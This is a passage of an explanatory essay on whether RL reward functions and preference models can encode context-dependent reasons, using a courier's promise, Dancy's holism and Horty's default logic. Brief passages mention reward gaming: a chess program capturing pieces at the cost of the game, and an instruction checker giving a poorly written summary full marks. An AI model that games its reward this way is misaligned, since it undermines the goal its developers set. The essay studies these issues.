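# Whether reward functions can capture context-dependent reasons for action

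## What are a reason for action and a reward function?

Suppose a courier promises to deliver a parcel. The promise is a reason to deliver it, and remains one even if it starts to rain or a better-paid job turns up. But if the sender got the promise by lying about what is in the parcel, then on a common view the promise gives the courier no reason to deliver it. Many everyday reasons hold only under certain conditions, which people rarely mention when they state the reason.

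Developers steer many AI systems with numbers, which are much simpler than reasons. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number called a reward after each action, and training adjusts the system to increase the total. For chatbots, the number often comes from a second model, which developers have fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. Can such numbers capture a reason and the conditions under which it applies? Philosophers and computer scientists have detailed accounts of reasons and rewards, respectively, but Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) observe in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that attempts to build ethical agents with reinforcement learning typically overlook the philosophy.

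### Reasons, motives and verdicts

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action or against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) credits the phrase "counts in favour" to T. M. Scanlon. Philosophers tend to hold that these reasons are facts, because only what is true can count in favour of anything. If the courier wrongly remembers making a promise, no promise counts in favour of the delivery, though the courier may still be acting sensibly.

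A person can be motivated by a consideration that does not favour the action. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister might instead introduce it because her husband sells low-sugar drinks, which motivates her but does not favour the tax. Othello is motivated to kill Desdemona by her supposed infidelity, and his belief in it explains the killing, but she is faithful, so what he takes to be a reason does not even exist.

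Saying that a trained system "maximised the reward" at best explains what it did. Knoks and Slavkovik call that answer uninformative as a justification. Asking whether a reward function captures reasons means asking about normative reasons, that is, whether the reward rises and falls with the facts that favour or disfavour an action. A reward function can do this even if the system has no motives and doesn't understand what a promise is.

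Most of these reasons are pro tanto reasons, meaning that they count to some extent but can be outweighed. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but you also have a reason not to if it will embarrass someone. Whether you ought to tell it, all things considered, depends on which reason outweighs the other. In an example from Knoks and Slavkovik, you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and then come across a drowning child. Saving the child is plainly right, but your promise is still a reason to go to dinner, which helps explain why you feel that you should apologise to your friend afterwards.

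A promise obtained by deceit was never a reason to act, so nothing has to outweigh it. Philosophers call the deceit a disabler. A courier who discovers the sender's lie and drives home therefore owes the sender no apology. Breaking the promise is right in this case, as it is when a stronger reason outweighs the promise, so an observer with a record of only the verdicts could not tell whether the promise was outweighed or disabled.

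### States, rewards and policies

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's classic textbook, set out the formal problem in a chapter called *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step the system is in a state, which is the information on which it can base a choice. It takes an action, receives a reward, and enters a new state. The reward function is the rule that fixes the reward for each state, or for each action in a state. A policy is the rule that picks the action in each state, or gives each action a probability. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return is the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

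$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a delivery robot's task has three states: the parcel is at the depot, in the van, or delivered. At the depot, the robot can wait for a reward of 0 or load the parcel for a reward of −1, since loading uses energy. From the van, it can deliver the parcel for a reward of 10, and all rewards after that are 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, loading at once and then delivering gives a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Waiting one step first gives 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and waiting forever gives 0, so the best policy is to load at once and then deliver. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, so the best policy is to wait at the depot forever, because waiting gives 0 and loading gives −1.

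Nothing in these three states records how the sender obtained the promise. Delivery earns 10 whether the sender lied or not.

Standard reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which can't depend directly on the past. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) let a reward depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, partly because a reward that depends on whole histories becomes very hard to learn as the histories get longer. But the designer decides what goes into the state, so a Markov reward can still reflect past events if the state records them. Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

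Their point also applies to promises, though they don't discuss them. A designer can keep the reward Markov by splitting the depot and van states in two, one version for an honest promise and one for a promise that rests on a lie, and giving a reward of 10 for delivery in the honest version and 0 in the other. After a lie, loading and delivering has a return of −1 and waiting has a return of 0, so the best policy is to leave the parcel where it is.

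Knoks and Slavkovik consider whether the 10 is itself the reason to deliver, and they raise two problems with this reading. First, an action usually has several reasons for and against it, whereas the reward for an action in a state is one number. They find this less worrying when the same action can lead to different outcomes with different rewards. Second, and more seriously in their view, reasons come in kinds, such as promises and harms, so one would expect them to be more than numbers that can always be added up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports related doubts among philosophers about whether reasons combine by simple addition and whether every pair of reasons can be compared.

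Both objections seem right if the number is meant to represent the reasons. They have less force if the reward only has to pick out the right action in every situation, whatever the reasons. The robot with the split states meets this more modest aim, although the number 10 does not refer to a promise.

### The reward hypothesis

How far the modest aim can reach is disputed, and the boldest position is the reward hypothesis. It holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace it to the computer scientist Richard Sutton in 2004. Examples in Sutton and Barto show its appeal. A robot that loses one point for every time step in a maze has an incentive to get out quickly, and a robot that gains one point per empty can will collect cans. They also warn that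 the reward has to track the real goal, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may do so even when that loses it the game.

Bowling and colleagues state the hypothesis more precisely. They define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over the possible histories of what a system observes and does. The hypothesis is true if, for every such ranking, some reward function and discount put all policies in the same order as the goal does. They show that this holds for Markov rewards only when the ranking obeys certain axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) describe the hypothesis as a presupposition that frames the rest of the field, and they urge designers to be aware of what they might give up by writing down a reward. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* goes further and claims to disprove the hypothesis, using counterexamples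 that include risk aversion.

"Deliver the parcels you promised to deliver, unless the sender lied" is a goal in the ordinary sense of the word, so if the hypothesis is true, some reward function expresses it. But that function could exist without any training procedure finding it. This is a pressing concern for chatbots, because their developers do not write most of the reward function by hand.

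### How comparisons become rewards

No one has a formula for how helpful an answer is, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that such comparisons are often easier and more reliable than asking people to score an answer directly. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the standard process into four stages. Developers fine-tune a language model by supervised learning, collect preferences between pairs of answers, fit a preference model (also called a reward model) to those preferences, and then train the language model further on the preference model's scores. In the terms used for the robot, the prompt is the state, the answer is the action and the language model is the policy.

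The preference model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 73% chance, and so do scores of 102 and 101, so a raw score doesn't measure how good an answer is in absolute terms. Training fits the scores by lowering the average of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. The loss is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%, and training changes the scores more in the second case.

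In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a full example from the chip company NVIDIA. They assembled 82,000 preference pairs. Some came from public datasets with human annotations, and they made others by having a stronger language model answer a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, so that the bad answer was fluent and hard to spot. They then trained a 72-billion-parameter preference model on the pairs. In the last stage, the language model produced eight answers to each prompt, the preference model scored them, and training made the answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. The preference model received the question and the final answer, but not the reasoning behind it. The score can therefore depend on a condition that affects which answer is better only if that condition appears in the question or the final answer.

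The usual objective for the last stage has a second term, as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) sets out:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL term measures how far the policy $\pi$ has drifted from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the language model after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalised. Wang and colleagues leave this term out. Another variant, direct preference optimisation, fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate preference model.

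### Three questions about one parcel

The question of whether reward functions capture conditional reasons can be about representation, learning, or explanation. The representation question is whether some reward function or preference model ranks the actions correctly both when the sender was honest and when the sender lied. The learning question is whether training on the available data actually produces such a function. The explanation question is whether a failure of representation or learning is the cause when a trained system misbehaves in a new context.

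The robot with the split states shows that a reward function can represent a context-dependent reason, at least for a single parcel. Developers write conditions into real rewards too. Wang and colleagues found that an automatic instruction-checker, used alone as the reward, gave a badly written summary full marks as long as it stayed under the word limit. For some of their models, they therefore combined the checker with the preference model. An answer that passes the check gets 1 plus a rescaled preference score, and an answer that fails gets 0, however well written it is. They do not describe this in terms of reasons, but in their formula quality counts in an answer's favour only if the answer passes the check.

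Even if a reward function can express a context-dependent reason, a model may not learn it from human comparisons. Suppose the sender was honest in every comparison people made. One preference model always scores delivery higher, and another does so unless the sender lied. The two can give identical scores on every pair in the data. Their Bradley-Terry losses are then identical, so the comparisons provide no evidence for the model with the condition over the other. Abel and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2021 paper on Markov reward, where they study which tasks a reward can express and leave the dynamics of learning to later work.

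Explaining a system's behaviour is harder still. If a trained dispatch system sends out a parcel although the sender plainly lied, the preference model may lack the condition that the sender be honest. Or it may include the condition, but the policy, trained only on honest senders, may have learned to send every parcel to the address on its label. The behaviour can also be right even though the reward lacks the condition, because the reference policy already refused dishonest senders and the KL term kept the trained policy close to it. To find the cause, one would have to add the condition to the reward, train again, and see whether the behaviour changes.

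Causes are just as hard to separate in real cases. After Wang and colleagues trained their models on preference scores, results on IFEval, a test of strict instruction-following, fell by 12 to 21 points. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to an overlap in meaning between the training and test prompts, and add that the preference model rewards qualities people like even when these conflict with the instruction. Only the second explanation looks like a missing condition, and we can't tell from the size of the drop how much each one contributed.

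## What makes a fact a reason in one situation and not in another?

We can't tell whether a reward function leaves out a condition without some idea of what a condition is and how it relates to the reason. Much of the philosophical argument about this responds to Jonathan Dancy, whose *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) sets out a vocabulary that many of his opponents now also use.

Dancy calls his view the holism of reasons in *Moral Particularism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this view, a fact that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the opposite side. Atomists hold that a fact that is a reason in one situation is the same reason wherever it occurs. In one of Dancy's main examples, something looks red to you, which is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you think you have taken a drug that makes blue things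 look red and red things look blue, the red look is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Dancy insists that you then have no reason to believe it is red, not even one that is defeated by stronger evidence.

Dancy finds the same pattern in reasons for action. The fact that an action is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it if you want to protest against a law that interferes in private life. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a seminar handout by the philosopher Selim Berker, collects more of Dancy's cases. If you borrowed a book from a friend, that is a reason to return it to them, unless they stole it from the library. The fact that an action would be fun is usually a reason to do it, but when a boy squashes worms for fun, his pleasure counts against the action.

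Holism is a claim about what is possible. As Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), a holist can accept that some facts always count the same way in practice, and claims only that they could have counted differently. So even if promises have been reasons in every one of a long run of cases, that is no evidence that they are reasons unconditionally.

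Dancy takes holism about reasons for belief to be beyond dispute, and finds it incredible that moral reasons should follow a different logic. Berker doubts the claim about belief. Someone could say that a thing's looking red is still a reason to believe it is red, but that your knowledge of the drug outweighs it. So even the drug example depends on distinguishing a reason that has disappeared from one that has been outweighed.

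### The roles a fact can play

In *Ethics Without Principles*, Dancy uses a promise to distinguish the roles a fact can play in reasons for action. Suppose you do something because you promised to, and nobody forced you to promise. The promise favours the action, but it would have been no reason to act if someone had extracted it by force. Dancy calls the absence of force an enabler because it lets the promise count as a reason without itself favouring the action. Nobody has ever forced you to promise to mow your neighbour's lawn, for example, and that is no reason to mow it. Other facts can strengthen or weaken an existing reason, which makes five roles in all: favouring, enabling, disabling, strengthening and weakening.

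| Role | What the fact does | In the courier's case |
|---|---|---|
| Favourer | Counts in favour of the action | The courier promised to deliver the parcel |
| Enabler | Allows another fact to be a reason | The sender told the truth about the contents |
| Disabler | Stops another fact from being a reason | The sender lied about the contents |
| Intensifier | Strengthens a reason | No one else can deliver the parcel today |
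| Attenuator | Weakens a reason | Another courier could easily take the parcel |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* groups enablers and disablers as conditions, and intensifiers and attenuators as modifiers. Ralf Bader's "Conditions, Modifiers and Holism" (2016) uses the same pair of terms in its title. Conditions and modifiers affect what you should do only through their effect on something else that has weight. Philosophers disagree about how many basic roles there are. Berker adds "flippers", which turn a reason for an action into a reason against it, while Vorobej (2012), in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*, tries to reduce Dancy's scheme to two relations, favouring and supplementing.

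It isn't always obvious whether a fact outweighs a reason or removes its force. You should keep a joke to yourself if it would cause embarrassment or if it is offensive. The embarrassment seems to outweigh the humour, but McKeever and Ridge suggest that the offence may leave the humour with no force.

Telling the two descriptions apart takes more than one verdict, because an outweighed reason can still prevail if the opposing reason weakens or another reason supports it, while a disabled reason contributes nothing in either case. Suppose the courier's promise has a weight of 25 and a reason to stay at home has a weight of 30. The courier should stay at home, and should also stay at home if the sender lied and the promise has no weight. If the reason to stay at home drops to 10, the courier should deliver if the sender was honest but not if the sender lied. Now suppose that reason stays at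 30, but delivering would also please the recipient, which adds 10 to the case for going. If the weights add up, the courier should deliver for the honest sender, with 35 against 30, but not for the one who lied, with 10 against 30.

### Do the conditions belong to the reason?

Atomists can accept all of these verdicts, but they reply that Dancy has described only part of each reason. The courier's full reason is that he freely promised a sender who told him the truth, and that fact counts in favour of delivery wherever it occurs. Likewise, your full reason to return the book is that you borrowed it from its rightful owner. Atomists conclude that a reason seems to vary between situations only when its conditions are left out.

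Dancy answers that if we include such conditions in the reason, it keeps growing. It starts as "I promised", becomes "I promised, and the act is not immoral", and soon has to include the absence of duress. He sees no obvious place for this to stop. Even if it did, the result would be what he calls an "elaborate guarantee" that one of the facts in the description is a reason, and the absence of duress would still not count in favour of doing anything.

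In *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons*, Berker defends the atomist on both points. Atomists deny that Dancy divided the facts correctly in the first place, so they aren't combining a favourer with an enabler, as he suggests. Berker also finds it hard to think of more than three or four conditions for any of Dancy's cases, which seems a fair challenge to the claim that the list never ends. It is a weaker challenge to the distinction between roles, because even if there are only three conditions, none of them needs to count in favour of the delivery.

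Another atomist strategy is to concede the cases of promises and books and defend invariance only for more basic reasons. Dancy illustrates it with a trip to London to see his son Hugh. The fact that Hugh expects him is sometimes a reason to go and sometimes not, but on this view any reason it gives derives from something constant, such as the duty to keep promises. Others treat the virtues as constant, so that an act's being kind or honest always counts in its favour. Dancy replies that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate but is no better for that. *Ethics without reasons?* raises the objection that his examples all concern reasons that are not ultimate. It proposes that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action, a principle that looks harder to refute.

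The argument may partly be about how people talk. Finlay (2020), in *A “Good” Explanation of Five Puzzles about Reasons*, holds that a reason for an action is an explanation of why the action would be good in some way, and explanations depend on what we already take for granted. Rain explains why it would be good to take an umbrella, but not if you also know there is a gale. On this account, people can call almost any part of a full explanation "the reason" if their listeners already know the rest. If the courier's colleagues know about the promise but suspect fraud, he can tell them that the reason to deliver is that the sender was honest after all. He would mention the promise to colleagues who take the sender's honesty for granted.

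In *Being Realistic about Reasons*, T. M. Scanlon avoids having to choose between a short reason and a long one by treating being a reason as a relation between four things: a fact, an agent, the circumstances and an action. The courier's promise is the fact, and the sender's honesty belongs to the circumstances. The same fact can therefore be a reason in some circumstances and not in others, as holists claim. The relation still allows a general rule about which circumstances make a promise a reason. *Reason Holism, Individuation, and Embeddedness* lists both Bader and Scanlon as holists, and counts Scanlon among those who think holism is compatible with principles. The paper rejects Dancy's version of holism, arguing that the fact that serves as a reason cannot be picked out independently of its context and still be a reason.

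This dispute matters little to someone who only wants correct verdicts, since the delivery robot with the split states would get the same rewards whether the sender's honesty is an enabler or part of the reason. It matters more if the system has to explain its actions. A courier who said he was delivering the parcel because nobody had threatened him would have misunderstood why he should deliver it.

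### Why the conditions seem endless

Schroeder (2008), in *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting*, accepts that reasons vary with context but thinks philosophers are wrong to conclude that they defy generalisation. Schroeder compares claims about reasons with "all swans are white". No description of part of the world can guarantee that this is true, because a black swan may live somewhere else. The claim depends on the rest of the world because it is general, not because swans defy generalisation.

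He then argues that claims about reasons are general in the same way. If an infinite being listed everything that could be said for and against an action, most of the items would be too slight for a person to consider. So when people say that something is a reason, they usually mean that it is a fairly weighty one. But a consideration has its full weight only if nothing weakens it, and "nothing weakens it" is a general claim, like "there are no black swans". No partial description of a situation can guarantee that such a claim is true. That would explain why critics can always add another detail that seems to make a reason vanish.

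Schroeder suggests that some reasons that seem to vanish have only been weakened. He uses a well-known example about evidence. Suppose you see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt, cackle and hurry away. This is a good reason to believe that Tom stole a book. But if Tom has an identical twin, Tim, many philosophers have judged that what you saw is no longer a reason to believe that Tom is the thief. Schroeder adds a third identical sibling, Tam. Concluding that Tom did it would be worse with three siblings than with two. If so, your evidence against Tom must still have had some force when there were only two, and people mistook a weakened reason for no reason.

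The argument is persuasive about Tom, where evidence comes in degrees, but it is harder to apply to the courier. One could compare a sender who lied about the parcel's weight with one who hid a weapon in it. Delivering the weapon is worse, but the weapon is a new reason against delivery, so the comparison doesn't show that the promise still gave the courier any reason to deliver after the smaller lie. Still, Schroeder gives a reason to doubt that conditions either leave a reason intact or remove it entirely. When a condition comes in degrees, it may be more accurate to say that the reason weakens gradually.

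### Does holism rule out principles?

Dancy thinks holism supports particularism, which in its bold form is the view that there are no defensible moral principles. In the more careful form he later preferred, it is the view that moral thought doesn't depend on a suitable supply of principles. If holism is right, simple principles like "a promise is always a reason to do what you promised" are false.

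McKeever and Ridge reply that a principle can state the conditions under which a fact is a reason. One such principle is "if you made a promise freely, without being deceived, and to do something permissible, then your promise is a reason to keep it." This could hold without exception even though some promises are no reason at all. McKeever and Ridge cite Kant as an example. On their reading, he thought that an action's promoting someone's happiness counts in its favour when the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Kant would then be a holist about happiness who also believed firmly in principles.

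Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this depends on what morality is, which holism leaves open. If goodness were just pleasure without malice, the principle that such pleasure is good would be no accident, even though pleasure would count in favour of an action only when it was free of malice. They seem to be right that holism alone doesn't establish particularism. Dancy also needs the claim that the conditions under which a fact is a reason are uncodifiable, meaning that no finite statement can capture them.

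Particularists and their opponents usually accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. A complete enough description of a situation therefore fixes the right verdict, so in theory there is an enormous table that pairs every complete description with its verdict. Both sides agree that such a table is not a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing. Neither side discusses reward functions, but a reward function can be such a table if its states record everything that matters. So the right reward function could exist even if particularism is true, but it would be hard for a designer to write down or for a system to learn from limited examples.

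McKeever and Ridge also give a positive argument for principles. They argue that nobody could reliably judge new situations well, as some people do, unless a limited number of facts served as reasons and a limited number of conditions affected them in regular ways. Critics respond that we know plenty of things without any principles, and that few people are as wise as the argument requires. Hooker (2013), in *Introduction*, summarises a different argument for principles by Stephen Darwall. Darwall accepts holism and all of Dancy's roles, but argues that we can hold people to account only for breaking general rules that they could have known about. If that is right, rules are worth writing down even if they are not what makes actions right or wrong.

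### Reasons that hold by default

Holism implies that almost anything could be a reason against a rich enough background, even the colour of a shoelace, an example from the particularist Margaret Little. This is awkward for holists because pain surely has a closer connection with wrongness than shoelaces do, and the connection isn't just that pain matters more often. Dancy admits the problem and, in a passage that McNaughton and Rawling quote at length in *Contours of the Practical Landscape*, proposes that some considerations are default reasons, which "arrive switched on". If an action causes pain, we don't need to explain why this counts against it, but we would need to explain why the pain counted in its favour, perhaps because it was part of an athletic achievement.

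McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, conclude that the idea of a default reason doesn't work as an account of what reasons are like in themselves. If a default reason is one that needs no enabler, there are none, because every reason to do something depends on your being able to do it. Dancy could set aside enablers that every reason needs, such as this ability, and look only at those that particular reasons need. But if pleasure is a reason unless it is sadistic, one can say either that sadism disables the reason, which makes pleasure a default reason, or that the absence of sadism enables it, which means pleasure is not one. McKeever and Ridge regard these as two descriptions of the same thing. Likewise, saying that the courier's promise is a reason if the sender was honest gives the same result in every case as saying that it is a reason unless the sender lied.

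Requiring proof of honesty and assuming honesty by default are no longer interchangeable when the courier doesn't know whether the sender lied. He waits if he must establish honesty first, but loads the van if he may go ahead until he finds a lie. McKeever and Ridge allow that the idea of a default might be acceptable on a pragmatic reading, and guiding action under this kind of uncertainty is one practical use for it. Default logic, a formal system for reasoning with rules that have exceptions, makes the difference precise.

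Defaults also let us use a generalisation without listing every condition it depends on. Mark Lance and Margaret Little suggest that a generalisation such as "lying is wrong" holds in normal conditions, and that conditions can be abnormal for many reasons. A murderer may be at the door asking where your friend is hiding, or you may be playing a game in which everyone enjoys the deception. This keeps the generalisation short, but someone still has to recognise when conditions are normal.

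McNaughton and Rawling shorten the list differently, by allowing moral words into the description of a reason. They argue that an act's causing someone undeserved harm counts against it in every circumstance, even when it also counts in favour of the act because someone threatens to inflict undeserved harm on several people unless you inflict it on one. They suggest that when a lie is wrong, it also harms an innocent person or breaches fidelity, and that these always count against it. This gives constant reasons without a long list of exceptions, but "undeserved" and "fidelity" now contain much of what the list would have spelled out. McNaughton and Rawling concede that the notion of fidelity partly includes the idea that one always has a reason not to breach it.

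### Weighing without a formula

Knowing which facts are reasons doesn't tell the courier what to do, because the reasons may conflict. Dancy and many of his opponents agree that ordinary facts about an action determine the reasons for and against it, and that those reasons determine whether it is right. Particularists think that neither step follows a rule anyone could state in full. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) argues that this view leaves them with no coherent notion of a reason for action.

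Particularists explain a reason as something that counts in favour of an action. We normally understand this through the reason's effect on the verdict. If the reasons for delivery get stronger and nothing else changes, the case for delivery improves. But a particularist who denies that reasons combine in any statable way can't rely on this regularity. Lechler's *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?* describes the charge against particularists as a failure to show that individual reasons always contribute to the overall judgment. "Counting in favour" then seems to be a metaphor with no meaning. Berker argues that if the particularist instead accepts a rule for combining reasons, many exceptionless principles follow, and the position is no longer particularism.

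The objection is much less threatening to a holist who believes in principles. Such a holist can say that circumstances determine how much each reason weighs, and that a rule that can be stated then combines the weights. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, defends the image of a balance scale with weights that depend on context. The rule needn't be addition, and assuming that it must be is part of what philosophers call the additive fallacy. In Finlay's example, a forecast of rain is a reason to take an umbrella, and so is the fact that it is raining, but the forecast adds nothing once you can see the rain.

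The weight of a reason can even depend on which alternative an action is compared with. The encyclopedia's *Weighing Reasons* discusses a case by Frances Kamm in which you have promised to meet a friend at a café and pass a burning building with a child inside. You can save the child and suffer severe burns, keep your promise, or stand and watch. If you could only watch or save the child, watching would be permissible because of the burns. But it is wrong to watch when you could be keeping your promise. Suppose the reason to save the child weighs 100 and the reason to keep the promise weighs 25. The reason to watch must then weigh at least 100 when compared with saving the child but less than 25 when compared with keeping the promise, so no fixed weight works. The proposed solution is that avoiding burns is a strong reason to watch rather than save the child, but no reason to watch rather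 than go to the café, where you would also avoid them.

### Writing the conditions down

Suppose the courier's firm wants a written rule about when a promise is a reason to deliver. An atomist would advise it to define the promise narrowly enough to leave no exceptions, as a freely made promise to a truthful sender to deliver a lawful parcel. If Berker is right that cases like this involve only three or four conditions, the firm could list them all. Holists who accept principles, such as McKeever and Ridge, could endorse the same rule, but they would want it to list the promise separately from its conditions. A driver who asks why he is making a delivery would then be told "because we promised," without a list of the conditions that were met. On Scanlon's relational account, the rule would also have to specify the agent, since a promise made by one driver may give another driver no reason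 to do anything.

If the firm accepted Schroeder's argument, it would be more careful about yes-or-no conditions. A sender who forgot to mention that the parcel was heavy has perhaps weakened the promise without cancelling it, so the rule should be able to lower the promise's weight as well as remove it. On McNaughton and Rawling's approach, the firm could replace most of the list with "deliver when failing to do so would be a breach of fidelity", but it would then need drivers who can recognise such a breach. Whichever wording it chooses, the firm has to decide what drivers should do when they know nothing about the sender's honesty, because a list of conditions doesn't settle that.

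Dancy would warn the firm not to expect the rule to hold in every new case. He thinks an experienced judge knows a range of ways a fact can matter, much as an English speaker knows many uses of "and" without having a definition that covers them all. A firm that agreed with him would show its drivers many varied cases and trust them with the next one. Developers who collect comparisons instead of writing a reward by hand take a similar approach, though Dancy doesn't discuss them. They would need a model that, like his judge, can detect a relevant difference that no earlier case contained.

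## How can the conditions of reasons be stated formally?

A rule in ordinary English leaves the firm's drivers to work out how a promise, a lie and a competing reason interact. Nair and Horty (2014) argue in *The Logic of Reasons* that giving each reason a weight and choosing the action with the most weight behind it works only in simple cases. In one of their examples, Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, which gives you a reason to believe it. Rachael then tells you that Eric can't reliably tell birds from other objects. Her statement takes away your reason to believe that Tweety is a bird without giving you a reason to believe that it isn't, so there is no opposing reason to weigh.

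Several formal models try to represent such interactions. Three of them differ enough to be worth comparing on the courier's parcel.

### Rules with exceptions

A default rule supports a conclusion from a premise unless something defeats the rule. For example, "birds fly" lets you conclude that Tweety, a bird, flies until you learn that Tweety is a penguin. In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty proposes that a reason is the premise of a default rule that applies to the situation. His default theories consist of a set of facts, a set of default rules, and a priority ordering that ranks some rules above others.

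Suppose the courier promised to deliver the parcel today, but today is also his daughter's birthday, which is a reason to stay at home. We can write two rules:

$$\delta_1: \text{promised} \rightarrow \text{deliver} \qquad\qquad \delta_2: \text{birthday} \rightarrow \text{don't deliver}$$

Suppose also that the promise has priority, written $\delta_2 < \delta_1$. To get a verdict, we look for the right set of rules to act on, which Horty calls a proper scenario. Pick any set of rules as a candidate and provisionally accept their conclusions. Every rule in the theory then has some of these properties relative to the candidate:

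- It is triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the accepted conclusions.
- It is conflicted if its conclusion contradicts them.
- It is defeated if a triggered rule with higher priority supports the opposite conclusion.
- It is binding if it is triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated.

The candidate is a proper scenario if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it. (Horty adds a condition to stop a rule like "if A, then A" from supporting itself.)

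Two rules give four candidate sets. The empty set fails because the promise rule is binding but missing from it. The birthday rule alone fails because the promise rule defeats it. Both rules together fail because their conclusions contradict each other. Only the set containing just the promise rule passes, so the courier should deliver. The birthday rule is still triggered, so the birthday remains a reason to stay at home, although a defeated one.

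To represent a disabler, Horty adds the expression Out(δ), which means that the rule δ is excluded from consideration, and lets only rules that are not excluded be triggered. The firm can then write

$$\delta_3: \text{lied} \rightarrow \text{Out}(\delta_1)$$

If we add the sender's lie to the facts, the promise rule alone is no longer a proper scenario, because the lie rule is now binding too. The only proper scenario left consists of the lie rule and the birthday rule. With the promise rule excluded, nothing defeats the birthday rule, so the courier should stay at home.

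The difference from an ordinary conflict is clearer on a day without a birthday. The lie rule is then the only binding rule, and neither "deliver" nor "don't deliver" follows. The courier has no duty to deliver, but he may still do it as a favour. If the firm had written "lied → don't deliver" and given it top priority, he would have a duty to refuse. A lie that cancels a promise doesn't usually create a duty to do the opposite, so the exclusion rule seems the better description.

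One exclusion rule can exclude another. In Horty's version of the drug example, one drug makes everything look red, so taking it excludes the rule for inferring that a thing is red from its looking red. A second drug is an antidote, so taking it excludes the first exclusion, and looking red is a reason again. Similarly, in the courier's case, if the sender lied but confessed before the courier agreed to the job, a fourth rule, "confessed in time → Out(δ₃)", makes the promise a reason again.

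The firm can also use this device to have a driver who knows nothing about the sender either assume honesty or require proof of it. The rules above give the first policy, since the lie rule applies only once the courier learns of a lie. To require proof, the firm could exclude the promise rule by default, with no premise, and add a rule that lifts the exclusion when the courier knows that the sender is honest. Horty doesn't discuss these two policies in his lecture, but his definitions are enough to state them.

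One exclusion rule can cover many reasons at once. Horty borrows a case from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school and has promised to consider only his son's interests. Horty represents the promise with a general rule that excludes any default not concerned with the son's welfare. The rule excludes the worry that private schools undermine public education, so the good education the school provides decides the question. Colin doesn't need a list of everything he should ignore, but he still has to classify each consideration as about his son's welfare or not.

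### Is exclusion just a weight of zero?

If disabling were only an extreme case of weakening, Horty's extra machinery would be unnecessary. He quotes Dancy as asking why a reason that can be weakened could not also be "reduced to nothing", and he attributes a similar view to Schroeder. Horty himself had earlier defined exclusion as having a priority below some threshold.

His counterexample involves three officers. A captain orders you to do something, a major orders you not to, and a colonel orders you to ignore the major. You should apparently obey the captain. But the captain ranks below the major, so any threshold that excludes the major's order must exclude the captain's too. Horty accepts that this result is sometimes right. If the three are mathematicians, and the most reliable one says the second is too unreliable to trust, you should not trust the third, who is less reliable still.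 He gets that result by adding a principle that whatever ranks below an excluded rule is also excluded.

The example of the officers shows that a threshold on a fixed ranking is the wrong way to represent disabling. The example is less of a problem if each order has its own weight, because we can then set the major's weight to zero without changing the captain's. So it doesn't rule out representing disabling with numbers, as long as a condition can change the weight of one reason without changing the others.

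Horty's definitions also allow a low-priority rule to exclude a high-priority one. The philosopher John Pollock, who introduced the distinction between contradicting a reason and undercutting it, thought this should be impossible. Horty disagrees in general, though he grants that we may want to forbid it in cases like the army. If the courier's firm writes a rule that excludes a promise whenever a driver has a vague suspicion about the sender, that suspicion will be enough to make even the most important contract lapse.

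### Rankings that depend on the facts

So far the promise outranks the birthday whatever else is true. Horty removes this restriction by letting default rules have conclusions about priority. The firm could drop the fixed ranking and write:

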